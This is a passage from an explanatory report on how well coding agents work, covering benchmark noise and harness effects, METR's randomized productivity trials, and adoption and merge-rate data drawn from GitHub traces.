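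Liu and colleagues compared neighbors on the leaderboard using only the tasks that one agent had solved and the other had not. If the agents are equally good, each should win about half of these. A typical pair of neighbors in the top thirty disagreed on 61 tasks and differed by one in their totals, which is a split of 31 to 30. To rule out luck at the usual 5% level, the split would have to be about 39 to 22, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points. None of the 29 neighboring pairs came close. The agents may still differ in ability, but 500 tasks are too few to tell them apart. On the full SWE-bench test set, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of agents, the same method separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs.

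The top score on a benchmark is also biased upward, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose ten agents would each solve 75% of all possible tasks of this kind. On any particular 500 tasks, some would score a little higher than others by luck, and the leader's score would overstate its ability even if nobody had cheated and every test was fair. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of the benchmark's tasks and ranking the agents again. It estimated that the top score, 79.2%, was inflated by 0.9 percentage points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Each of the two tied leaders kept first place in only about 30% of the new rankings, and 13 of the 173 entries belonged in the leading group.

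Luck also affects scores because an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each combination of model, harness and settings ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied when the model was set to always choose its most likely next token. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference could lead to a different repair. Most published scores come from a single run, but *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), based on the same work, reports that detecting a real gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

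These differences are also small compared with the effect of the harness. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score varied by 29.8 points across nine harnesses, while the top thirty scores spanned 8.8 points. In a more recent example, Gorinova and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode and 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Claude Code's score was the lowest of the nine harnesses listed, so anyone who chose a tool by that leaderboard would avoid it.

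### Realistic requests and repeated attempts

Benchmark tasks also come with more detailed instructions than developers tend to write. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents to the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. The other benchmark issues included details such as steps to reproduce the bug or the expected behavior.

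Kim and colleagues used a language model to cut 381 benchmark issues down to the information developers usually provide and rewrite them in a casual style. They left the code and tests unchanged. All seven models they tried did worse, by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.1% to 36.7%. The ranking also changed a little. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, though the models in the middle were so close that this may be chance. The missing information caused the drop, and the casual style made little difference. Stating the desired behavior raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, while including steps to reproduce the bug gave no measurable benefit.

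The drop partly reflects the problem OpenAI found in its audits. When a request leaves out the desired behavior but the hidden tests still check for it, a reasonable repair can fail. A real developer would notice the misunderstanding and write a second message, which this experiment did not allow. So 6.4 points is an estimate of how much a terse request lowers the score on a first attempt, and an agent that asks good questions might recover much of that loss.

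A score from one attempt per task also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on a single try. Given five tries, it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so its results varied on 27% of tasks. A developer with a trustworthy automatic test can let the agent retry and get close to 76%, but a company that runs it unattended and needs it to work each time should expect closer to 49%. The gap was larger in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond issue resolution, where scores for succeeding in all three tries were a third to a half of those for succeeding in at least one.

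Newer models also have this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Small gaps between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

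Some of that growth is arithmetic, since 16 correct answers in a row are much harder to get than one. If its errors fell at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Consistency therefore has to be measured directly rather than calculated from the single-try score. The questions had nothing to do with programming, the models had no tools, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the figures are weak evidence about coding agents. Devstral-2's results are better evidence about coding agents, although it is a weaker model.

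### The case for benchmarks

METR says it is not claiming that benchmarks carry no information, and its results support that position. The oldest and weakest model had the shortest time horizon when judged by the grader and tied for the shortest when judged by the maintainers. Large differences in scores are more informative than small ones. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) criticize coding benchmarks in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, but accept that a large and consistent gap between two models is often a reasonable shorthand for a difference in ability. They object to scores that developers have trained for. Models with extra training on SWE-bench-style repairs improved little or not at all on other programming tasks, even when those tasks came from Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified.

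Benchmarks are also repeatable, which is how we know so much about their faults. Liu and colleagues downloaded published results instead of running any models themselves, and anyone who doubts their figures can do the same. METR could take its patches from runs that Epoch AI had already done, and OpenAI's engineers could read the test that required `get_annotation`. Outsiders can rarely check a company's figures for how many developers kept using its agent.

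Benchmarks also make agents easier to compare, because they give every agent the same tasks and can give them the same harness. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, so users of two agents may be judging them on quite different work. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a new run of current models in SWE-bench's own plain harness because the scores were not self-reported by the labs. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety first checked that its setup could reproduce OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4.

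Scores from different benchmarks are harder to compare, even when the benchmarks claim to test the same thing. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) examined the human solutions to 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. They measured how widely each change was spread across the codebase, how much of it was new code, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, including pairs that both claimed to test bug fixing or both claimed to test new features. Shayanfar et al. advise teams to pick the benchmark whose tasks most resemble their own past changes.

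Unlike evidence from use, benchmark results are available before a model is released. OpenAI uses them when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, a decision it has to make before any customer has tried the model. A retention figure is available only months after release, when developers may already have merged thousands of the model's patches.

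## Randomized trials of developers with and without AI

Benchmark scores and records of use don't show how long a developer would have needed without the agent. Researchers can estimate this with a randomized trial, by randomly choosing which developers or tasks get AI. With enough tasks, chance differences between the work done with and without AI average out, leaving the tool's effect. This measurement doesn't depend on what the developers believe about the tool's effect.

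### Trials of early Copilot

The best-known early trial, by Peng and colleagues, tested GitHub Copilot when it was still mainly an autocomplete tool. Programmers were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript, with or without Copilot. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) recounts that those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster and that less experienced programmers gained more. If "faster" means they took 55.8% less time, they worked about 2.3 times as fast.

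The task, writing a basic web server, suited the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that such a server probably resembles much of the model's training data, and that participants could see the automatic tests they had to pass. Participants also wrote new code, so they didn't have to fit it into an existing project.

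Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). The gain was concentrated among junior developers, and senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing measurable. Cui and colleagues report that access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft, but only by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

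Becker and colleagues object to measuring productivity by counting output such as pull requests. A developer with AI may split one change into two pull requests, which raises the count without getting more work done. Field experiments that use this measure have also had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites some randomized experiments with no significant change in merged pull requests and another with a significant rise.

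### METR's trial in early 2025

In a trial for METR, Becker and colleagues avoided the counting problem by defining each task before randomly assigning whether the developer could use AI for it. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for contributions.

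Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on, breaking up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that issue. If it was, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Otherwise they had to avoid all generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models.

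When developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR provided subscriptions and basic training, and 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers recorded their screens, sent their changes through the project's normal review, and reported their working time, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

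log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log *F* + error,

where *T* is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The proportional change due to AI is then *e*^(*β*) − 1. The forecast allows for the difficulty of the issue. This mattered because the issues with AI happened to look slightly harder from the start, and a plain comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%. With the adjustment, issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The estimate rests on 136 issues with AI and 110 without.

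The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. On average, an issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, though the developers afterward thought it had taken 80. Outside experts were even further off. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% cut in time and the machine-learning experts 38%.

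The developers had a fair idea of which issues would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for issues done with AI and 0.59 for issues done without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the work. Learning about this error may make people more cautious. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group, and METR suspects that they had such findings in mind.

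Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, reviewing the results and waiting. They were also idle slightly more often. One said that he "spends time on Twitter" while the AI is working. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI code.

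Like the person who wrote `kernS`, these developers knew their code so well that AI could save them little time. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence for this explanation, since the slowdown was larger on issues where developers rated their own experience highly. Some developers also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd line of code had to stay for compatibility with older data.

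### Objections to the slowdown

Measurement errors seem unlikely to explain this surprising result. Developers reported their own times, but on the issues where Becker and colleagues could check those reports against recordings, the reports gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%. About 12% of the issues had not been through review when the trial ended, so part of their time was an estimate. Extreme assumptions about that part in either direction still gave a slowdown of 14% to 23%. Hourly pay rewarded slow work, but it did so both with and without AI.

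Lack of practice with Cursor is a more serious possibility. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with it. The only developer initially thought to have more than 50 hours' experience was roughly 25% faster with AI, which suggested that mastery might take longer than the trial allowed. A second developer later told METR that he had understated his experience and had more than 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including his issues reduced the estimated gain for experienced users to about zero, though two developers are too few to show whether more practice helps.

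AI may also have led developers to do more than the issue required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.16), and longer code doesn't necessarily do more. But developers who said their work had grown in scope were slowed down less than the others.

The trial had only 16 developers, and they were not a random sample. Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down most programmers, and they say their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The slowdown looks real in the setting they studied, but its size is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

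### Continued use after a measured slowdown

AI slowed the developers down on average, but Becker and colleagues found that 69% of them kept using Cursor after the trial. An analyst with only the retention data would have missed the slowdown, even though this was a fairly good case by the criteria that make retention good evidence. The developers were experienced professionals who had tried the tool on their own work for weeks, chose for themselves whether to keep it, and could easily have gone back to a similar editor.

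The developers may have kept using Cursor because they mistakenly thought it saved them a fifth of their time. Becker and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, and suggest that the developers were getting something else of value from Cursor. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference in effort.

Developers may also have kept using Cursor for more ordinary reasons. It is a code editor with AI features added, so a developer could keep it and use the AI less. The 19% slowdown is an average, and Becker and colleagues estimate that AI sped up some of the developers, who may have been more likely to keep using Cursor. A tool that slows a developer down in code she knows well may also save her time elsewhere. One participant, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought AI had saved him three hours on it. High retention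 is therefore compatible with an average slowdown on the tasks that researchers measured, but the 69% retention rate doesn't show that developers will keep a tool that makes all their work slower.

### The benchmark results of the same models

Becker and colleagues treat the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than common benchmarks suggest. The conflict is smaller given the length of the tasks. Even under the automatic grader, METR later put the time horizons of the two Claude models at only 4 and 31 minutes. The issues in the trial took people who already knew the code two hours on average. Taken at face value, these horizons imply that the models would fail most such issues if left to work alone.

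However, the horizons would not have predicted a slowdown. The trial never required anyone to use AI, so a developer who knows that a model will probably fail can resolve the issue by hand and lose no time. She loses time only if she tries the AI in the hope that it will work, and then spends time on output that she throws away or rewrites. Benchmark scores don't measure this lost time. One participant spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before he reverted everything and did it himself.

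Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on their own in several of the trial's projects. The agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Maintainers later rejected many patches that had passed automatic grading for similar reasons. Such work could pass an automatic grader and still take an experienced developer longer to finish than writing the code herself would.

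### The follow-up with newer agents

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) describes a second METR trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. Many of the added projects were smaller or newer than those in the first trial. By then, open-source developers were increasingly using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Developers again specified each task before METR randomized it, but their pay had dropped to $50 an hour.

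| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The intervals for both groups in the second trial include no effect, so Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, is right to warn against taking the result as proof of an 18% boost, as some readers did. The evidence for a change between the trials is somewhat stronger. If the two estimates were independent, the published intervals would put the shift from +19% to −18% at a little over two standard errors, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the ten developers who came back were not a random selection from the original sixteen, and they chose which tasks to submit.

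In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that AI saves time on new code but that the gain shrinks or reverses on mature code. This would explain why Peng and colleagues found a large speedup and METR's first trial found a slowdown. METR's second trial doesn't clearly support the conjecture, because the new developers gained less than the returning ones even though their projects were more varied and often less mature. It doesn't refute the conjecture either, given its wide confidence intervals and the way developers joined. Michels and colleagues know of no study designed to test it.

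METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants. It regards the new data as very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, and calls its central estimate "likely a bad proxy for the real productivity impact". The main problem was that a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic AI users were missing from the study. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. That is a share of developers, not of tasks, and METR thinks selection affected only a minority of both.

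Some developers did not finish tasks they had submitted when those tasks were assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in that condition. If developers tend to abandon slow tasks, the completed ones make work without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task took 55 minutes, but she worked on it for only 15. Reporting 55 minutes hides much of the gain, while reporting 15 leaves out any time she lost by switching between tasks. If she runs several agents at once, she may not know what to report.

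Two further complications could bias the results, but the direction is unclear. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, which makes time saved a poor measure of value gained. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

To see how much withholding can matter, suppose a group of developers has work that would take 100 hours by hand. Repairs to familiar code make up 70 of those hours, and AI would cut that time by 5%. New features make up the other 30, and AI would cut that time by 60%. AI would save 3.5 hours on the repairs and 18 on the features, so the true reduction is 21.5%.

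Now suppose the developers withhold two-thirds of the features from the trial because they dread writing them by hand. The trial then contains 70 hours of repairs and 10 hours of features. AI saves 3.5 hours on the repairs and 6 on the features, which is 9.5 hours out of 80, or 11.9%. Randomization makes this estimate correct for the submitted tasks, but it is little more than half the true figure for all the work. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

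The gap can widen when developers refuse to join the trial. Suppose a second group of developers, with just as much work, spends 60 of its 100 hours on new features and 40 on repairs. AI would cut their time by 38%, so they refuse to join. The true average reduction for the two groups is then about 30%, but the trial's estimate is still 11.9%.

Based on this kind of reasoning, METR regards its estimate as probably a lower bound on the speedup. But the reasoning assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with. If AI actually cut the time for every task by 11.9%, developers could withhold the same tasks for the same reasons, and the trial would give the right answer. The first trial showed that we can't take their judgment for granted. They may still be able to tell where AI helps more, even if they overestimate how much it helps overall.

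In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the published data, separating the tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. AI cut the time on those tasks by an estimated 12%, compared with 5% on the rest and 6% across the whole sample. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up more. But the evidence is thin. TFD did not estimate the uncertainty and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. The split also mixes expectations with task length, because AI can only save an hour on a task that would otherwise take more than an hour.

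TFD also let the effect vary between developers, and the largest estimated speedup for any of them was 25%. Assuming that half of the relevant work was missing and that this half resembled the most favorable cases in the data, TFD estimated an overall speedup of 20%. This scenario is deliberately generous and not TFD's best guess, but it isn't an upper limit, because the developers who refused to take part may have gained more than anyone who stayed. One participant told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If he was right about the times, AI would have cut the time for those tasks by 90%, far more than anything in TFD's analysis.

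### What the refusals show

The refusals made the estimate unreliable, but they are also evidence of how much developers value AI. In early 2025, no developer objected to giving up AI in METR's recruitment conversations, although one said after the trial that he probably wouldn't take part again for that reason. By the end of the year, the objection was common enough to threaten the experiment. Because developers were turning down paid work on projects of their own choosing, their refusals are stronger evidence than favorable survey answers.

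Suppose a developer expects to spend half of her hours in the trial without AI and dislikes nothing else about taking part. If she refuses at $50 an hour, she is acting as if she would need more than $100 for each hour without AI, since the pay for two hours has to make up for the one without it. At the original $150, only someone who needed more than $300 would have refused. A developer who needed $200 all along would therefore have joined the first trial and refused the second, without any change in her opinion of AI. METR believes rising expectations were the main reason for the refusals, but accepts the lower pay probably contributed.

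The refusals are weaker evidence about speed. The developers in the first trial believed that AI saved them a fifth of their time, so they would have had a reason to refuse too. A refusal shows that a developer expects AI to make her work faster or more pleasant, and she can be wrong about the speed even if the work is more pleasant. The later developers had better agents and more experience with them, so their expectations may have been more accurate, but their refusals can't confirm this.

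Another possible reason for the refusals is that developers now depend on AI too much to work without it, which is how Bowley interprets them. One participant compared returning to the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. That may mean only that working with AI is faster. But if developers lose practice, working by hand takes them longer, so *T* in the uplift formula rises and so does the measured uplift, even though the agent has not improved. Becker and colleagues had raised the same concern about people who use AI for many hours. A trial that compares the same people with and without AI cannot show whether uplift rose because the agent improved or because the developers lost practice.

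### Experiments that fix the task

METR has considered several ways around these problems. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive trials, which might lead more people to accept the no-AI condition. It could also assign each developer to work always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more AI enthusiasts would probably refuse to join. A third option is to give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did. This removes the choice of tasks, but the work is less like what developers ordinarily do.

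In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, and beginners with the agent did as well as more skilled students. Since the chatbot could not see the students' code and refused most larger requests, the comparison provides little evidence about the agent's advantage over the tools developers would otherwise use.

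Students who had used the agent then scored much lower on questions about their own code than those who had used only the chatbot. When all the students had to add features to their game with only the chatbot, the agent group lost most of its early advantage. It still did slightly better, but it had started from better code, and Balepur and colleagues found that it did worse after they adjusted for the quality of that code. This adjustment is risky, because a student who wrote equally good code with only the chatbot was probably more skilled to begin with, and a 12-question quiz can only partly correct for that. The lower comprehension scores do not depend on this adjustment. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a separate randomized trial with 52 developers, also found that AI lowered comprehension scores, except when developers used it for explanations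 instead of having it do the work.

The students knew they understood their code less well, and they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. Unlike the developers in METR's first trial, they were right about the speed. Their preference didn't account for the problems that their weaker understanding would cause, mostly later, when somebody had to change the code.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, tested much newer models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a language model training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, with no group working without AI. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

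This design avoids the refusals because everybody gets an AI model and nobody can withhold a task. It is also closer to a benchmark than METR's earlier trials. The pilot used a single task, and participants could measure their progress by timing the script, whereas a maintainer's judgment of a pull request is harder to check along the way. The time limit counted people's active work, so the speedup reflects how much human attention was saved, which may differ from how much elapsed time was saved.

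The pilot also does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If a person working alone would need *H* hours to reach the same performance, the uplift is *H*/8 with Opus 4.6 and *H*/4.4 with Fable 5. The second uplift is 1.8 times the first whatever *H* is. Uplift could have risen from 2 to 3.6, or from 0.5 to 0.9, and in the second case people would still be faster without AI.

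## Observed use in repositories and companies

Developers who won't work without AI drop out of trials, but their work still appears in the code they publish and in their employers' logs. These records cover far more people than any trial. However, the developers chose whether to use an agent, so researchers have to find out who used one and estimate what those people would have done without it.

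### How researchers detect agents in public code

Claude Code adds a co-author line to its commits by default. Researchers look for this line and for agent instruction files, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. A pull request's label or branch name may also show that it came from an agent, for example when the branch name begins with `codex/`. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists such traces for dozens of agents.

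Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of a coding agent's use. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an index of more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching only for Anthropic's own address as the author found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The same index contained only 843 commits by Codex, although Codex ranks first in a separate dataset of agents' pull requests. Counting only pull requests would have missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters found through commits.

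The choice of trace also affects what agents appear to do. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents appear mainly to add new features when researchers study pull requests, but mainly to do maintenance when they study commits. Differences between the work of Codex and Claude Code in public data may therefore reflect differences in how their code is submitted.

Some agent-written code carries no record of the agent's involvement. Developers may let an agent write the code and then commit it themselves, and a maintainer who squashes a pull request into a single commit can erase the agent's signature. Some projects also forbid crediting an AI. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the instruction files of popular projects and found that 7.4% of the files with rules about commit messages forbid such credit, while 3.5% require it.

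Traces can also overstate use. An instruction file shows that somebody prepared a project for an agent, but not that anyone used one. Of the projects in which Khosravani and Mockus found Claude configuration files, 63.6% also had commits by Claude. In the rest, developers may have hidden Claude's work or not used it at all.

### Adoption rates on GitHub

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful estimate of adoption, based on 128,018 GitHub projects. Each had at least 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active in the three months before sampling. In February 2026, the researchers found agent files, or instructions to keep such files out of the repository, in 12.08% of the projects. Among the other 112,551 projects, they found 12,951 with commits or pull requests that carried an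 agent's mark. Together, the two groups make up 22.20% of the sample.

The upper estimate of 28.66% allows for projects that hide both kinds of trace. Of the projects with evidence of agent files, only 61.03% also had marked commits. If marked commits reveal the same share of adopters among projects without agent files, the 12,951 found there imply

12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220 adopters.

This assumption could make the estimate too high or too low. Some projects with an agent file may never have used an agent, so the division may count adopters who don't exist. Developers who keep their agent files private may also be more likely to turn off signatures, so the true figure could be higher still. Robbes and colleagues call the upper estimate a very rough approximation. The detection itself seems sound, since they checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand and found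 clear errors in at most 2% of each.

However, a project counts as an adopter after a single marked commit. Of the projects with visible agent files, 34.6% had no marked commits, and only 18.8% had marks on more than a fifth of their commits. Use was even lower a few months after the first agents came out. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) studied popular projects with at least one agent pull request between May and July 2025. The median project had only one or two such pull requests. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors had taken part in one, including as reviewers.

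Adoption grew faster after Claude Code came out in February 2025, and faster again in May, when Codex and several rivals appeared. It slowed in the autumn, then rose sharply in early 2026. Robbes and colleagues note that this last rise is consistent with the release of better models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025. That explanation is reasonable, but product launches also bring publicity and can introduce new signatures. A developer who moved from Copilot in an editor, which usually leaves no mark, to an agent that signs its commits would count as a new adopter in these data even if the AI did no more of the work than before.

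New projects use agents much more than older ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after August 29, 2025.

| Measured in April 2026 | Older projects | New projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated adoption | 26.46% to 32.89% | 71.83% to 76.15% |
| Projects with agent files in which over a fifth of commits are marked | 21.1% | 41.2% |

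The sampling rules probably exaggerate the difference. A new project had at most seven months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and an agent makes both easier. Suppose that half of 1,000 new projects use agents, and that 40% of these reach the thresholds, compared with 20% of the others. The sample would then contain 200 projects with agents and 100 without, so adoption would appear to be 67% when it was 50%. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may have this effect.

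Unmarked agent work biases the figures the other way. The median commit without an agent's mark adds 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. Robbes and colleagues doubt that people suddenly began writing so much more per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of the commits labeled as human.

The number of projects is also a poor measure of how many people use agents. One developer created more new repositories with agent traces than Microsoft did. In *Agentic Much?*, about a third of the projects that had adopted agents had traces of several, but this may only mean that different contributors preferred different tools.

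By October 2026, Zarzycki found an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` file in 26.3% of 22,854 active projects with at least 1,000 stars, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The count covers only these two files in each project's main folder and omits projects where only commits reveal agent use, so it doesn't show that adoption stalled after April. In the April data, only 12.29% of older projects had agent files of any kind, though that sample included many less popular projects.

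These figures all measure how widely agents have spread, and greater capability would not necessarily produce any particular figure. Older and new projects had access to the same agents in April 2026, but their adoption rates differed by a factor of more than two. Using an agent is easier in a new project than in an established codebase with its own rules and reviewers, and people who start projects in 2026 may also like agents more.

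### Volumes, merges and reviews

The latest counts come from the Coding Agents Index, which tracks the traces agents leave on public GitHub. Its December edition, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), attributes 225.8 million units of output to 22 agents and 83% of that total to Claude Code. The units differ between agents, so the ranking reflects how output is recorded and counted as well as popularity. Replit's agent saves a commit after every prompt, while the Index counts Codex in pull requests. Ten small requests to Replit's agent could therefore add ten units, while the same ten changes made with Codex in one pull request would add one.

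Figures are easier to interpret when they give a share of a single unit, such as pull requests. Of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests sampled up to late November 2026, 17.8% had a mark left by an agent, nearly always Claude Code. Like the Index's other figures, this is a minimum, because the count misses private code, squashed commits and disabled signatures, according to Amplifying's *Methodology*.

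The weekly totals are less trustworthy. In August, Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) put Claude Code at 514,000 marked pull requests a week and 18% of the most recent pull requests. By late November the weekly total had reached 1.9 million, but the share was 16.9%. Both sets of figures can be right only if the number of public pull requests nearly quadrupled in about three months. A change in what the search picks up seems at least as likely, and Amplifying warns that its largest estimates can vary by 30% to 40% between runs.

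Over the same months, the count for Copilot's agent fell from 13,954 a week to 170, and for Google's agent Jules from 22,843 to 9. The December edition treats Copilot's decline as real and still describes Jules as a fast riser. Two large products are unlikely to have lost almost all their users at once, so the tracker has probably stopped detecting most of their activity. This happened with Codex in November 2025, when an old marker stopped working and the agent briefly seemed to disappear.

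The Index also records how many pull requests developers merge and how often someone else reviews them first. The review figures below cover merged pull requests in projects that belong to an organization or have at least 10 stars.

| Agent, August 2026 | Pull requests merged | Merged ones with a human reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 92% | 44.4% |
| Codex | 87.5% | 32% |
| GitHub Copilot | 68.4% | 79.5% |
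| Cursor | 64.6% | 70.7% |
| Devin | 60.3% | 32% |

Of the 268 merged pull requests in the December edition's sample, all from July 30 to August 28, 56% had no human reviewer. The figures for each agent are rough because the sample is small and split among several agents.

A merge rate of 92% mostly shows that developers rarely open pull requests for agent work they don't want. A developer with Claude Code can choose a suitable task, ask for corrections, and open a pull request only once she is happy with the result. In many projects she can then merge it herself. METR's agents had one attempt at issues that somebody else had picked. These differences help explain why the merge rates here are higher than in METR's review, where maintainers found about half of the patches that passed the tests unfit to merge.

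A product's workflow also affects its merge rate, regardless of the quality of the agent's code. Developers usually refine Codex's work privately before opening a pull request, while Copilot's agent opens a draft at the start and revises it in public. As of October 2025, developers had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's. When Robbes and colleagues excluded drafts, Copilot's rate rose to 93.1%.

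The Index counts a review only if it comes from a person other than the pull request's author, so a pull request with "no human reviewer" may still have been read by a person. Copilot's agent opens pull requests from its own account, so the developer who assigned the task counts as a reviewer when she reviews the result. A developer who opens a pull request for Claude Code's work under her own name does not count as a reviewer, however carefully she reads it. This could explain part of the gap between the two agents, but not why Devin, which also has its own account, gets so little review.

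Merge rates measure how much of an agent's output developers accept. If the tasks and review standards were the same, a more capable agent should have more of its work merged, but the public figures control for neither. Developers may give a better agent harder tasks, so its merge rate could stay the same or fall.

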